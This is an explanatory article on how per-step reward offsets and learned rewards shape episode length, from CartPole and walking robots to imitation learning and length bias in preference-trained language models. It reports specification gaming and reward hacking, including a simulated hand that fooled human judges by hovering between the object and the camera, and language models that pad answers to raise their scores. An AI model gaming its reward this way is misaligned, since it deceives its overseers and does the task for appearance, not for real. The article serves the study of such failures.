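# Length bias in preference-trained language models compared with per-step reward offsets in reinforcement learning

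## Rewards, episodes and training on preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have long used it on games and robots, and since about 2019 also on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In both settings, a flaw in the reward can change how long the agent continues. If a designer adds a constant to the reward of every step in a classical task (a per-step reward offset), the agent may prolong the task or end it early. If a developer trains a language model on people's preferences between answers, its answers tend to get longer, because the learned score that stands in for those preferences is higher for long answers than their quality warrants, a flaw known as length bias.

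### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, works through a standard example called CartPole. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged upright on top of it. At each step the agent observes the state, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The state has to contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The angle alone would not be enough, since a leaning pole may be falling or swinging back up. The agent then picks an action, a push of fixed force to the left or right. Physics determines the next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is always a single number. In CartPole the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on the track. The episode terminates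 at the first step that breaks either limit.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards in one episode. Designers often discount the sum. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and an episode of T steps,

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1).

A policy that drops the pole after 20 steps earns an undiscounted return of 20, and one that lasts 200 steps earns 200. At γ = 0.99, they earn about 18 and 87, and no policy can earn more than 100, however long it balances the pole. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that might never end and gives more weight to rewards that come sooner.

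The usual convention treats the end of an episode as arrival in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. An agent that ends an episode therefore gets zero instead of whatever it would have collected by continuing. CartPole is a variable-horizon task, meaning that the agent's behaviour affects how many steps an episode lasts. Its reward is a survival bonus, a positive reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. The bonus is harmless in CartPole because staying up is the whole task, but in a task that ought to finish, the same bonus can give the agent a reason not to finish.

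An agent's incentive to prolong an episode depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. Suppose an agent balancing a pole gets a reward of 0 at each step and −1 when the pole falls. With discounting, a later fall reduces the return by less, so the agent still learns to balance. Without discounting, every policy that eventually lets the pole fall gets a return of −1, whether that happens at step 20 or step 2,000, and only a policy that never lets it fall does better.

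### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. To write an answer, the system draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this process in the terms above. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the new state is the old text plus the chosen token. The end-of-sequence token leads to the absorbing state, and its reward is the score for the whole response. The reward for every earlier token is zero. There is no discounting, so a given score counts the same after 50 tokens as after 500.

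A language model therefore controls its own episode length, and far more directly than the CartPole agent does, because it can continue just by avoiding the end-of-sequence token, while the agent has to keep a pole balanced. If a model gave that token a probability of 1 in 100 at every position, its responses would average 100 tokens. Lowering the probability to 1 in 200 would double the average without changing the information stored in the model or how it ranks the other tokens. Real models stop at sensible places rather than at random, but training can still change the length of their responses easily.

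The model's choice of length is limited. Han and Hu assume that generation always ends, and note that developers enforce this in practice with a maximum response length. Papers differ on what happens at that limit. *Hista and Numca* (2026), which covers estimating the value of half-written responses, treats reaching the maximum as termination and assigns the text its reward there. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which covers when a model should abandon a line of reasoning, allows a nonzero reward only at the end-of-sequence token, so a response cut off at the limit would receive zero reward.

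Lambert describes the standard preference-training set-up more coarsely, as a one-step episode (a bandit problem) in which the prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action. If the reward comes only at the end and is not discounted, this description and the token-by-token one give the same return for the same response. But a long answer is a long episode in the token-by-token description, whereas in the one-step description length is just a property of the action, like tone.

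### From comparisons to a score

CartPole has a reward that is easy to write down, but "a helpful answer" does not. A model can instead learn the reward from comparisons, which people find easier to give than absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. One network learned a reward that accounted for people's choices while the agent trained on that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.

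For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual pipeline to work by Ziegler and colleagues. The pipeline starts with a model that has learned to answer questions by imitating good examples. This model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one. These judgments can come from different sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three collections of such pairs: one labeled by human annotators, one in which the Stack Exchange answer with more upvotes won, and one in which a model wrote both responses and the loser was the one written under an instruction to be unhelpful. All three record which response won but not why, so a feature that merely tends to accompany winning can become part of the learned reward.

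The next stage turns the comparisons into a score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If R(y) is the score of response y, then

P(y₁ preferred) = logistic(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the first response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

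The reward model is the network that produces R. Developers usually build it from the question-answering model, with a final layer that outputs one number in place of token probabilities. Training minimises −log logistic(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and about 1.31 when it trails by 1, so correcting wrongly ranked pairs reduces the loss most. Training the reward model takes little data by the standards of language models. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning after it.

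### Training against the score

In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy. It writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The simplest algorithms of this family raise the probability of every token in a response that scored above average. This reinforces each choice to continue as well as the final choice to stop. If longer responses score better, the policy learns to produce the end-of-sequence token later, even if length was never an explicit criterion.

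The score on its own makes a poor target. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler algorithms for this stage, warns that the text loses coherence when a policy maximises it without restraint. The standard remedy is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure), a cost on the policy for departing from the reference model it started from. The policy maximises the average of

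R(y) − β·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how much a departure costs. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

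The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β). Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, and one scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response about twelve times as often. Real training stops short of the optimum, but because the score is in the exponent, a small, consistent error in it can still cause a large change in behaviour.

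Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges that optimal form so that β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop.

### Checkable answers

Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking function replaces the reward model. Lambert gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program against a set of tests. An explanation of opportunity cost has no answer key, so a person or a reward model has to assess its clarity and completeness.

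The checker leaves far less room for error, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for that reason. Style also doesn't affect its reward. A correct solution earns 1 whether it takes three lines or three pages, so extra length raises the expected reward only when it makes a correct answer more likely. But reasoning models still go through a good deal of preference training, and the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an influential open model of 2025, mixed the two kinds of reward.

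### Specification gaming

An agent that scores well on the stated reward while missing its purpose is usually said to be specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that a better algorithm makes the problem worse because it finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

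An agent can still exploit a reward learned from people. In the 2017 experiments on human preferences, a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formalises the general problem by distinguishing the true reward from the proxy that the agent optimises. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A reward model fitted to a few tens of thousands of comparisons is not guaranteed to meet this strict standard.

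Both effects of length can fit the definition of specification gaming, but so can the flipped Lego block, so the shared label is little help in identifying causes. With a survival bonus, an agent receives reward at every step, so each extra step adds to its total. In the standard set-up for language models, the model receives no reward until the last token, when the whole answer is scored. Even so, Singhal and colleagues found that outputs got longer after preference training in all three of their settings. An agent that stays alive to collect reward and a model that keeps writing to raise its score behave alike, but this may or may not have the same cause.

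## What a constant added to every step's reward does

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward of every step, whatever the state or action. The return of an episode that lasts T steps changes by cT. With discounting it changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)·c = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ).

Both expressions depend on the agent's behaviour only through T. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the constant shifts all returns by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of policies. In a variable-horizon task, a policy with longer episodes gains more from a positive c and loses more from a negative one.

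Take two policies that return G₁ and G₂ under the original reward and last T₁ and T₂ steps. Without discounting, the offset brings them level at

c* = (G₁ − G₂) / (T₂ − T₁),

and the ranking reverses beyond that value. A small offset can overturn a large advantage if the lengths differ enough. A policy that is ahead by 50 loses its lead at c = 0.5 if its rival lasts 100 steps longer.

The effect depends on the convention that the absorbing state gives zero reward. If the designer added c there too, every policy would receive c forever, each return would rise by c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies would not change. Adding a constant once per episode also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scale does not matter as long as every response gets a score.

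### A goal and a pit

A small gridworld can produce the effect in both directions. The agent moves one square per step and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Reaching the goal, four steps from the start, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. Walking straight to the goal returns 10 − 4 = 6, while staying away from the goal until the limit returns −100.

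Adding 1.2 to every step's reward changes it from −1 to 0.2. The straight walk then returns 10.8 and loitering returns 20. By the formula above, loitering returns more than the straight walk once c exceeds 106/96, or about 1.10. An agent that can count its steps can do even better by waiting for 96 steps and then walking to the goal, for a return of 30. That agent starts to delay as soon as c exceeds 1, because each step's reward is then positive.

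Now suppose the offset is negative and a pit worth −20, which ends the episode, lies one step from the start. If each step's reward is −k, reaching the goal returns 10 − 4k and falling into the pit returns −20 − k, so the pit has the higher return when k exceeds 10. Each step's reward is already −1 without the offset, so this happens when the offset is below −9. The agent then takes the −20 and gives up the 10 at the goal to avoid three more steps.

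| Behaviour | Steps | Original return | Return with c = 1.2 | Return with c = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 4 | 6 | 10.8 | −34 |
| Step into the pit | 1 | −21 | −19.8 | −31 |
| Loiter until the limit | 100 | −100 | 20 | −1,100 |
| Loiter, then reach the goal on the last step | 100 | −90 | 30 | −1,090 |

Stronger discounting raises the value of c above which loitering earns a higher return than the straight walk, from about 1.16 at γ = 0.99 to about 2.11 at γ = 0.9.

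*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or preferences, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes, for instance because its learned reward is negative everywhere, does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version.

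*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. Death has an implicit value of zero, which does not change when a designer shifts all the other rewards. If those rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome for the agent. If they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. The paper suggests that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would terminate itself if it became intelligent enough to threaten people.

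### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, and some additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

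F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. This leaves γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The absorbing state has a potential of zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did in between.

In the gridworld, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then gains 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away. Every route to the goal collects a total of 4, including one that wanders for 90 steps first, and an agent that never arrives collects less than 4. Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

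A constant offset meets the condition only if the task never ends. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives F = c at every step. But if the task can end, the potential has to drop to zero in the absorbing state, so the offset at the last step must be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This equals the discounted total the agent would have collected by staying forever, which is 100 for a survival bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99. An ordinary survival bonus omits this larger final offset, so it gives the agent a reason to stay.

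In continuing tasks, which never end, adding a constant c to every reward can't change the ranking of policies, but it can make learning harder. The constant raises every state's value (the discounted reward the agent expects from there on) by c/(1 − γ). A learning algorithm has to estimate this large common amount before the small differences between actions stand out. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) remove it by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward. They tested this on a queueing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority, with −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 added to all the rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, behaved very differently across the five versions without centering, but much the same with it. On the original task at γ = 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering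 and 0.51 with it.

Naik and colleagues warn against using reward centering on tasks that end. In a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the average reward is −1. Subtracting that average would turn every reward into zero, so an agent that never reached the goal would receive the same total reward as one that went straight there.

### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

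Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. The best-known example is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 1998 paper in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent received a reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it could ride in circles and collect the progress reward on every lap. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, the penalty for riding away would cancel the reward for riding back, and a full circle would earn nothing.

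The bicycle and the racing boat that circled to hit the same green blocks gained reward by carrying on, but only because they kept repeating a particular rewarded movement, so neither is an offset case. A boat that idled at the starting line would have scored nothing, whereas an agent with a survival bonus can collect it through any behaviour that avoids ending the episode. A designer can cancel an offset by subtracting a constant from every step's reward, but fixing a loop requires changing the reward for the repeated movement. In the cases of the flipped Lego block and the hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the fault was in what the reward measured and had little to do with the length of the episode.

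### Bodies that learn to stand still

True cases of a constant reward offset are easiest to find in simulated walking. Several tasks in MuJoCo, a standard benchmark of simulated bodies, give a survival bonus at each step until the body falls. For the humanoid, the bonus is 5 per step. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) points out that a humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps scores 5,000, less a small penalty for effort. Earlier work had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as the thresholds for learning the task, and a motionless humanoid easily passes the lower one.

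Mania and colleagues trained policies by making random changes to their parameters and moving towards the changes that scored better. With the constant per-step bonus in place, this method found policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues then removed the bonus during training, restored it only for evaluation, and reported average scores above 11,500 on the humanoid, the highest in the literature at the time.

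A score of 11,500 also means that standing still was never the best policy, even with the bonus. A humanoid that walks for 1,000 steps collects the same 5,000 in bonus, plus reward for moving forward. The bonus hinders learning earlier, while the agent still walks badly. An attempt that ends in a fall after 50 steps loses 950 steps of bonus, worth 4,750, and the reward for moving a short distance can't make up for that. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, where small changes to the policy lower the return but a very different policy would raise it.

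In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained Walker2D, a two-legged figure, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. Its reward function also rewards forward speed and penalizes effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. They used the TD3 algorithm, with ten runs per bonus size, and scored all the policies without the bonus so that a larger bonus would not inflate the scores.

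The bonus of 1, the benchmark's default, did significantly better than the other two. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced and never stepped forward. With no bonus, a basic gait was too hard to discover, and the walker fell forward. This is likely because falling forward immediately earns some reward for speed, while the untrained agent loses only later rewards that it has not yet learned to collect. With the bonus, an early fall forfeits enough reward for the agent to learn balance, but if the bonus is too large, the agent avoids stepping because it might fall.

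Removing the bonus helped Mania and colleagues but ruined the walker, perhaps because the learning algorithms differ. TD3 explores by adding random noise to the agent's actions, while the random search changes the policy's parameters and then lets the policy act without noise. Mania and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's designers added the bonuses to help policies with random actions, since the randomness keeps the body moving anyway. Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently, and three values on one simulated body provide little evidence about the best bonus size elsewhere.

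How the agent controls the body also matters. Reda and colleagues also tried having the policy set target joint angles and a simple controller move the joints to them. One fixed set of angles is then enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus, so the agent got stuck more easily, most of all in Walker2D. They solved this by training first from a wider range of starting poses and returning to the usual start once the agent had a basic gait.

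### Costs that reward an early end

When rewards are negative, an agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps how the total cost or reward varies across different ways of controlling an inverted pendulum, a task much like CartPole. When the objective was a cost, ending the episode early if the pendulum left a permitted region created a local optimum at which the agent simply ended the episode. When the objective was a positive reward, the same termination rule made the search easier. The paper recommends either penalizing the final step or adding a survival bonus (also called an alive bonus) to every other step.

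Ending episodes early is common because it works well with positive rewards. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground and gives zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling if staying up would have earned more than zero. It also keeps the training data from filling with characters struggling on the floor.

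A designer can give the constant the wrong sign by accident. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on a method for smoother humanoid walking, describes moving a reward function from a simulated humanoid to the Unitree G1, a much shorter robot. The code gave an alive bonus only if the body was at least 1.1 metres high, but the G1 stands at 0.793 metres, so the policy never received the bonus and lost 10 on every step instead. After the threshold was lowered to 0.61 metres, the policy received the bonus 94.1 per cent of the time and training was no longer degenerate. The researchers still couldn't reproduce the improvement in smoothness, so the reversed bonus can't have been the only obstacle.

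A penalty for time doesn't guarantee a quick finish either, if some steps are exempt. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy solving an optimisation problem decides at each step whether to call a computationally demanding simulator. Each call gives a reward of −1 and any other step gives 0, so a policy that never called the simulator and never finished would earn 0, the maximum. The researchers therefore added a penalty of −(L − l) − 1 to every episode that ends without reaching its target, where L is the largest number of calls allowed and l is the number made. The calls have already contributed −l, so every failure totals −L − 1, which is 1 lower than the total for a success that uses all L calls.

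In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) had to stop an agent from prolonging treatment. The agent recommends ventilator settings in intensive care and earns up to 1 per step for keeping blood oxygen, acidity and other measurements within safe ranges. The main aim is to get the patient off the ventilator, but these rewards add up for as long as the patient stays on it. They therefore subtract 1 at every step, so the safe-range reward and the offset sum to between −1 and 0.

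On its own, this change would favour anything that ends the episode early, including the patient's death. A further term therefore rewards days alive and off the ventilator. It is zero for a patient who dies on the ventilator, and it falls if the patient has to go back on the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues add this term at every step too, so its sum again depends on the episode's length. If a patient recovers after T days of ventilation in a 30-day window, the undiscounted sum is proportional to T(30 − T), which rises until day 15. The penalty of 1 per step has to outweigh that rise as well.

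### Survival bonuses in current robotics

Roboticists still use survival bonuses deliberately. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, pay a constant reward on every step when they train walking policies for the G1 and two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid. They want to discourage premature termination and to keep the total reward positive. Their other rewards make this a real concern. For each quantity that the robot should copy from human motion, such as its joint positions, the reward is proportional to

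5·e^(−x/10) − x²,

where x is the size of the error after scaling. This turns negative once x passes about 2. Large deviations also end the episode, so without the bonus an agent that copied badly could gain by deviating further. Here one per-step constant protects against an incentive that the rest of the reward might create.

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses a weaker per-step bonus. A simulated rat earns 0.2 for every step the episode continues, while the terms for matching a target speed have a combined weight of 0.8. Training episodes last at most 100 steps, so the bonus can add no more than 20. The paper describes the bonus as discouraging early termination without shaping behaviour. That is true for two gaits that both last the full 100 steps, but the bonus favours a cautious gait over a faster one that sometimes falls.

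Agents can become too cautious even when a survival bonus is not the main problem. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a robot learning from scratch often stops short of the hardest terrain, such as balance beams and stepping stones, because continuing risks a fall. Other teams often add a reward for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot has no way to track its position. It instead gets a bonus whenever its forward speed is within a loose band around the commanded speed, so it can slow down to climb but gets no bonus for standing still.

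## Per-step offsets hidden in learned rewards

In most of the walking and ventilator examples, a designer put the constant into the reward, but a reward learned from data can contain a constant that nobody wrote. If an agent learns from demonstrations, the formula that turns a network's output into a reward can make the reward positive at every step or negative at every step. If it learns from comparisons, the data may not determine the constant, in which case some incidental detail of the training does.

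### The sign of an imitation reward

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. In the adversarial version, whose best-known algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. For each state and action it outputs D, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. The agent earns more for steps with a higher D. Two formulas for the reward are common:

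- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
- log D, which is never positive

Both increase with D, so they rank single steps in the same order. But when D is 0.5, meaning the discriminator rates both classes equally likely, the first formula gives 0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69. The absorbing state gives zero under both, so the first formula includes a survival bonus for every step and the second a penalty, regardless of what the expert did.

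In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) work through an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator's output, D, depends on how common each move is in the expert's data and in the agent's. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so D is 0 for that move and the reward is zero.

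With base-10 logarithms, −log(1 − D) is about 0.3 for the move from 1 to 2 and 0.477 for the move into the goal. (Natural logarithms would multiply both by 2.3 and leave the comparison unchanged.) At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- expert's route: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- route with the detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The agent does better by going round once more than by copying the expert. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for entering the goal, and here it is 63 per cent.

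GAIL's retraining of the discriminator as the agent changes hardly helps here. As the agent loops more, entering the goal becomes rarer in its data and so looks more typical of the expert, which raises its reward. But the reward grows only logarithmically, so at this discount factor the agent would have to loop about 10¹⁵ times per episode before entering the goal became worth more than another loop. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a similar result for an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. Looping then returns at least as much as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and in practice γ is usually close to 1.

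The agent in the three-state task gains reward by repeating one high-reward move, much as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of a constant reward alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They fixed the output of an untrained discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

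Jena and colleagues ran the same check in five small gridworlds where the agent has to complete a task. In two of them, only completing the task ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal beside lava |
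|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −log 0.5, no discriminator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| log 0.5, no discriminator | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent almost never finished, even with 1,000 demonstrations, and its episodes ran to the time limit. A constant penalty solved the empty room without any demonstrations, because the agent could stop the penalty only by reaching the goal. The same penalty failed completely when the agent had to open a red door before a blue one, because opening the blue door first also ended the episode.

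### Which tasks suit which sign

Published implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* tested three implementations of GAIL on its pair of three-state tasks. Two prolonged episodes, so they matched the expert when every step was worth +1 and did worse than random when every step was worth −1. The third ended episodes early and had the opposite results. A researcher who tried only one implementation on one kind of task could easily mistake the effect of the bias for good or poor learning.

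The strong results for −log(1 − D) in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) need not contradict the case against that formula, because a per-step offset would produce the same pattern. Wang tried eight reward formulas on six tasks with simulated bodies, and −log(1 − D) came close to or exceeded the expert's score on all six. Four of the tasks, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, can end early if the body falls, so a survival bonus helps. The negative formula, log D, scored about zero on those four but did about as well as −log(1 − D) on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length.

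The size of the constant matters too. Wang also tried D itself as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.7 and is roughly D plus a survival bonus of 1. With the expert's score set to 1, agents trained with D scored 1.01 on Hopper and 1.08 on Walker2d, while those trained with e^D scored 0.56 and 0.24. Wang suspects that e^D hinders early learning because it gives a reward of at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. Similarly, the two-legged walker learned only to balance when its survival bonus was 5.

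A formula that can be positive or negative does not remove the offset either. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative below, and it did best in their gridworlds. Wang found that it scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a likely cause. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so D is low and almost every reward is negative. The agent then learns to end the episode before it has learned to imitate. In a gridworld where the aim is to finish, this early pressure to end the episode does less harm and may even help.

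### Paying the agent after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues trace these biases to the absorbing state, whose reward is zero by convention while the discriminator sets all the others. Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. They add an entry to the state description that is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, and set all the other entries to zero after the end. The discriminator then sees absorbing states from both the expert's episodes and the agent's, and rates them like any other state. If the absorbing state's learned reward is r_a, ending the episode adds

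γ·r_a / (1 − γ)

to the return at the last step. With an undecided discriminator and the formula −log(1 − D), every step before the end and every step after it gives 0.69. All policies then get the same return, and the survival bonus is gone. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this sum directly made training much less stable than letting the algorithm estimate it step by step.

They tested the remedy on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks on a table. The arm had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no reward after the episode ended, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, whereas the new algorithm quickly learned to imitate them. That algorithm also uses log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, so the absorbing-state reward may not explain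 all of the improvement.

The remedy has a weakness in tasks that can end in several ways. Once an episode ends, the state description is the same whether the agent reached the goal or touched lava, so the later rewards are the same too. The discriminator can distinguish the endings only by the steps that lead up to them, and a long stream of later rewards can outweigh those few steps. In the table above, the method found the red door among four only 26 per cent of the time, about the same as opening a door at random. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the algorithm, with a different reinforcement learning method from the original.

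### Episodes that never end

Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips, removed variable-length episodes. This avoided the offset problem, but their stated reason was that they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only source of guidance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* explains that a rule that ends the episode when a robot falls over contains information about the task, even if the agent never sees the true reward. The Hopper run with the untrained discriminator suggests how much information such a rule can provide, since the rule and a constant positive reward were enough for the agent to reach a third of the expert's score.

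For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues replaced early termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended, so play formed one continuous episode for the agent even though the games still restarted. Under either arrangement, adding a constant to the reward at every step cannot change the ranking of policies.

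One of their agents prolonged play anyway. People normally kept comparing new clips as the agent's behaviour changed, but in one variation all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The learned reward then covered only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not contain. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

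The endless rallies arose because the learned reward apparently did not value scoring, so prolonging a rally was as good as winning the point. This resembles a survival bonus, since the agent keeps something going that it ought to finish, but a rally is not an episode. In a continuous task, no constant could have caused the endless rallies, and subtracting one would not have stopped them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons during training, which would not fix an arbitrary constant.

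### Comparisons that leave the constant open

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why more comparisons may not determine the constant added to each step's reward. The usual method scores each clip, or segment, by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores. If both segments are n steps long, adding c to the reward of every step raises both scores by cn. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores, so it stays the same. Even unlimited comparisons between segments of equal length would fit the original reward and the shifted one equally well.

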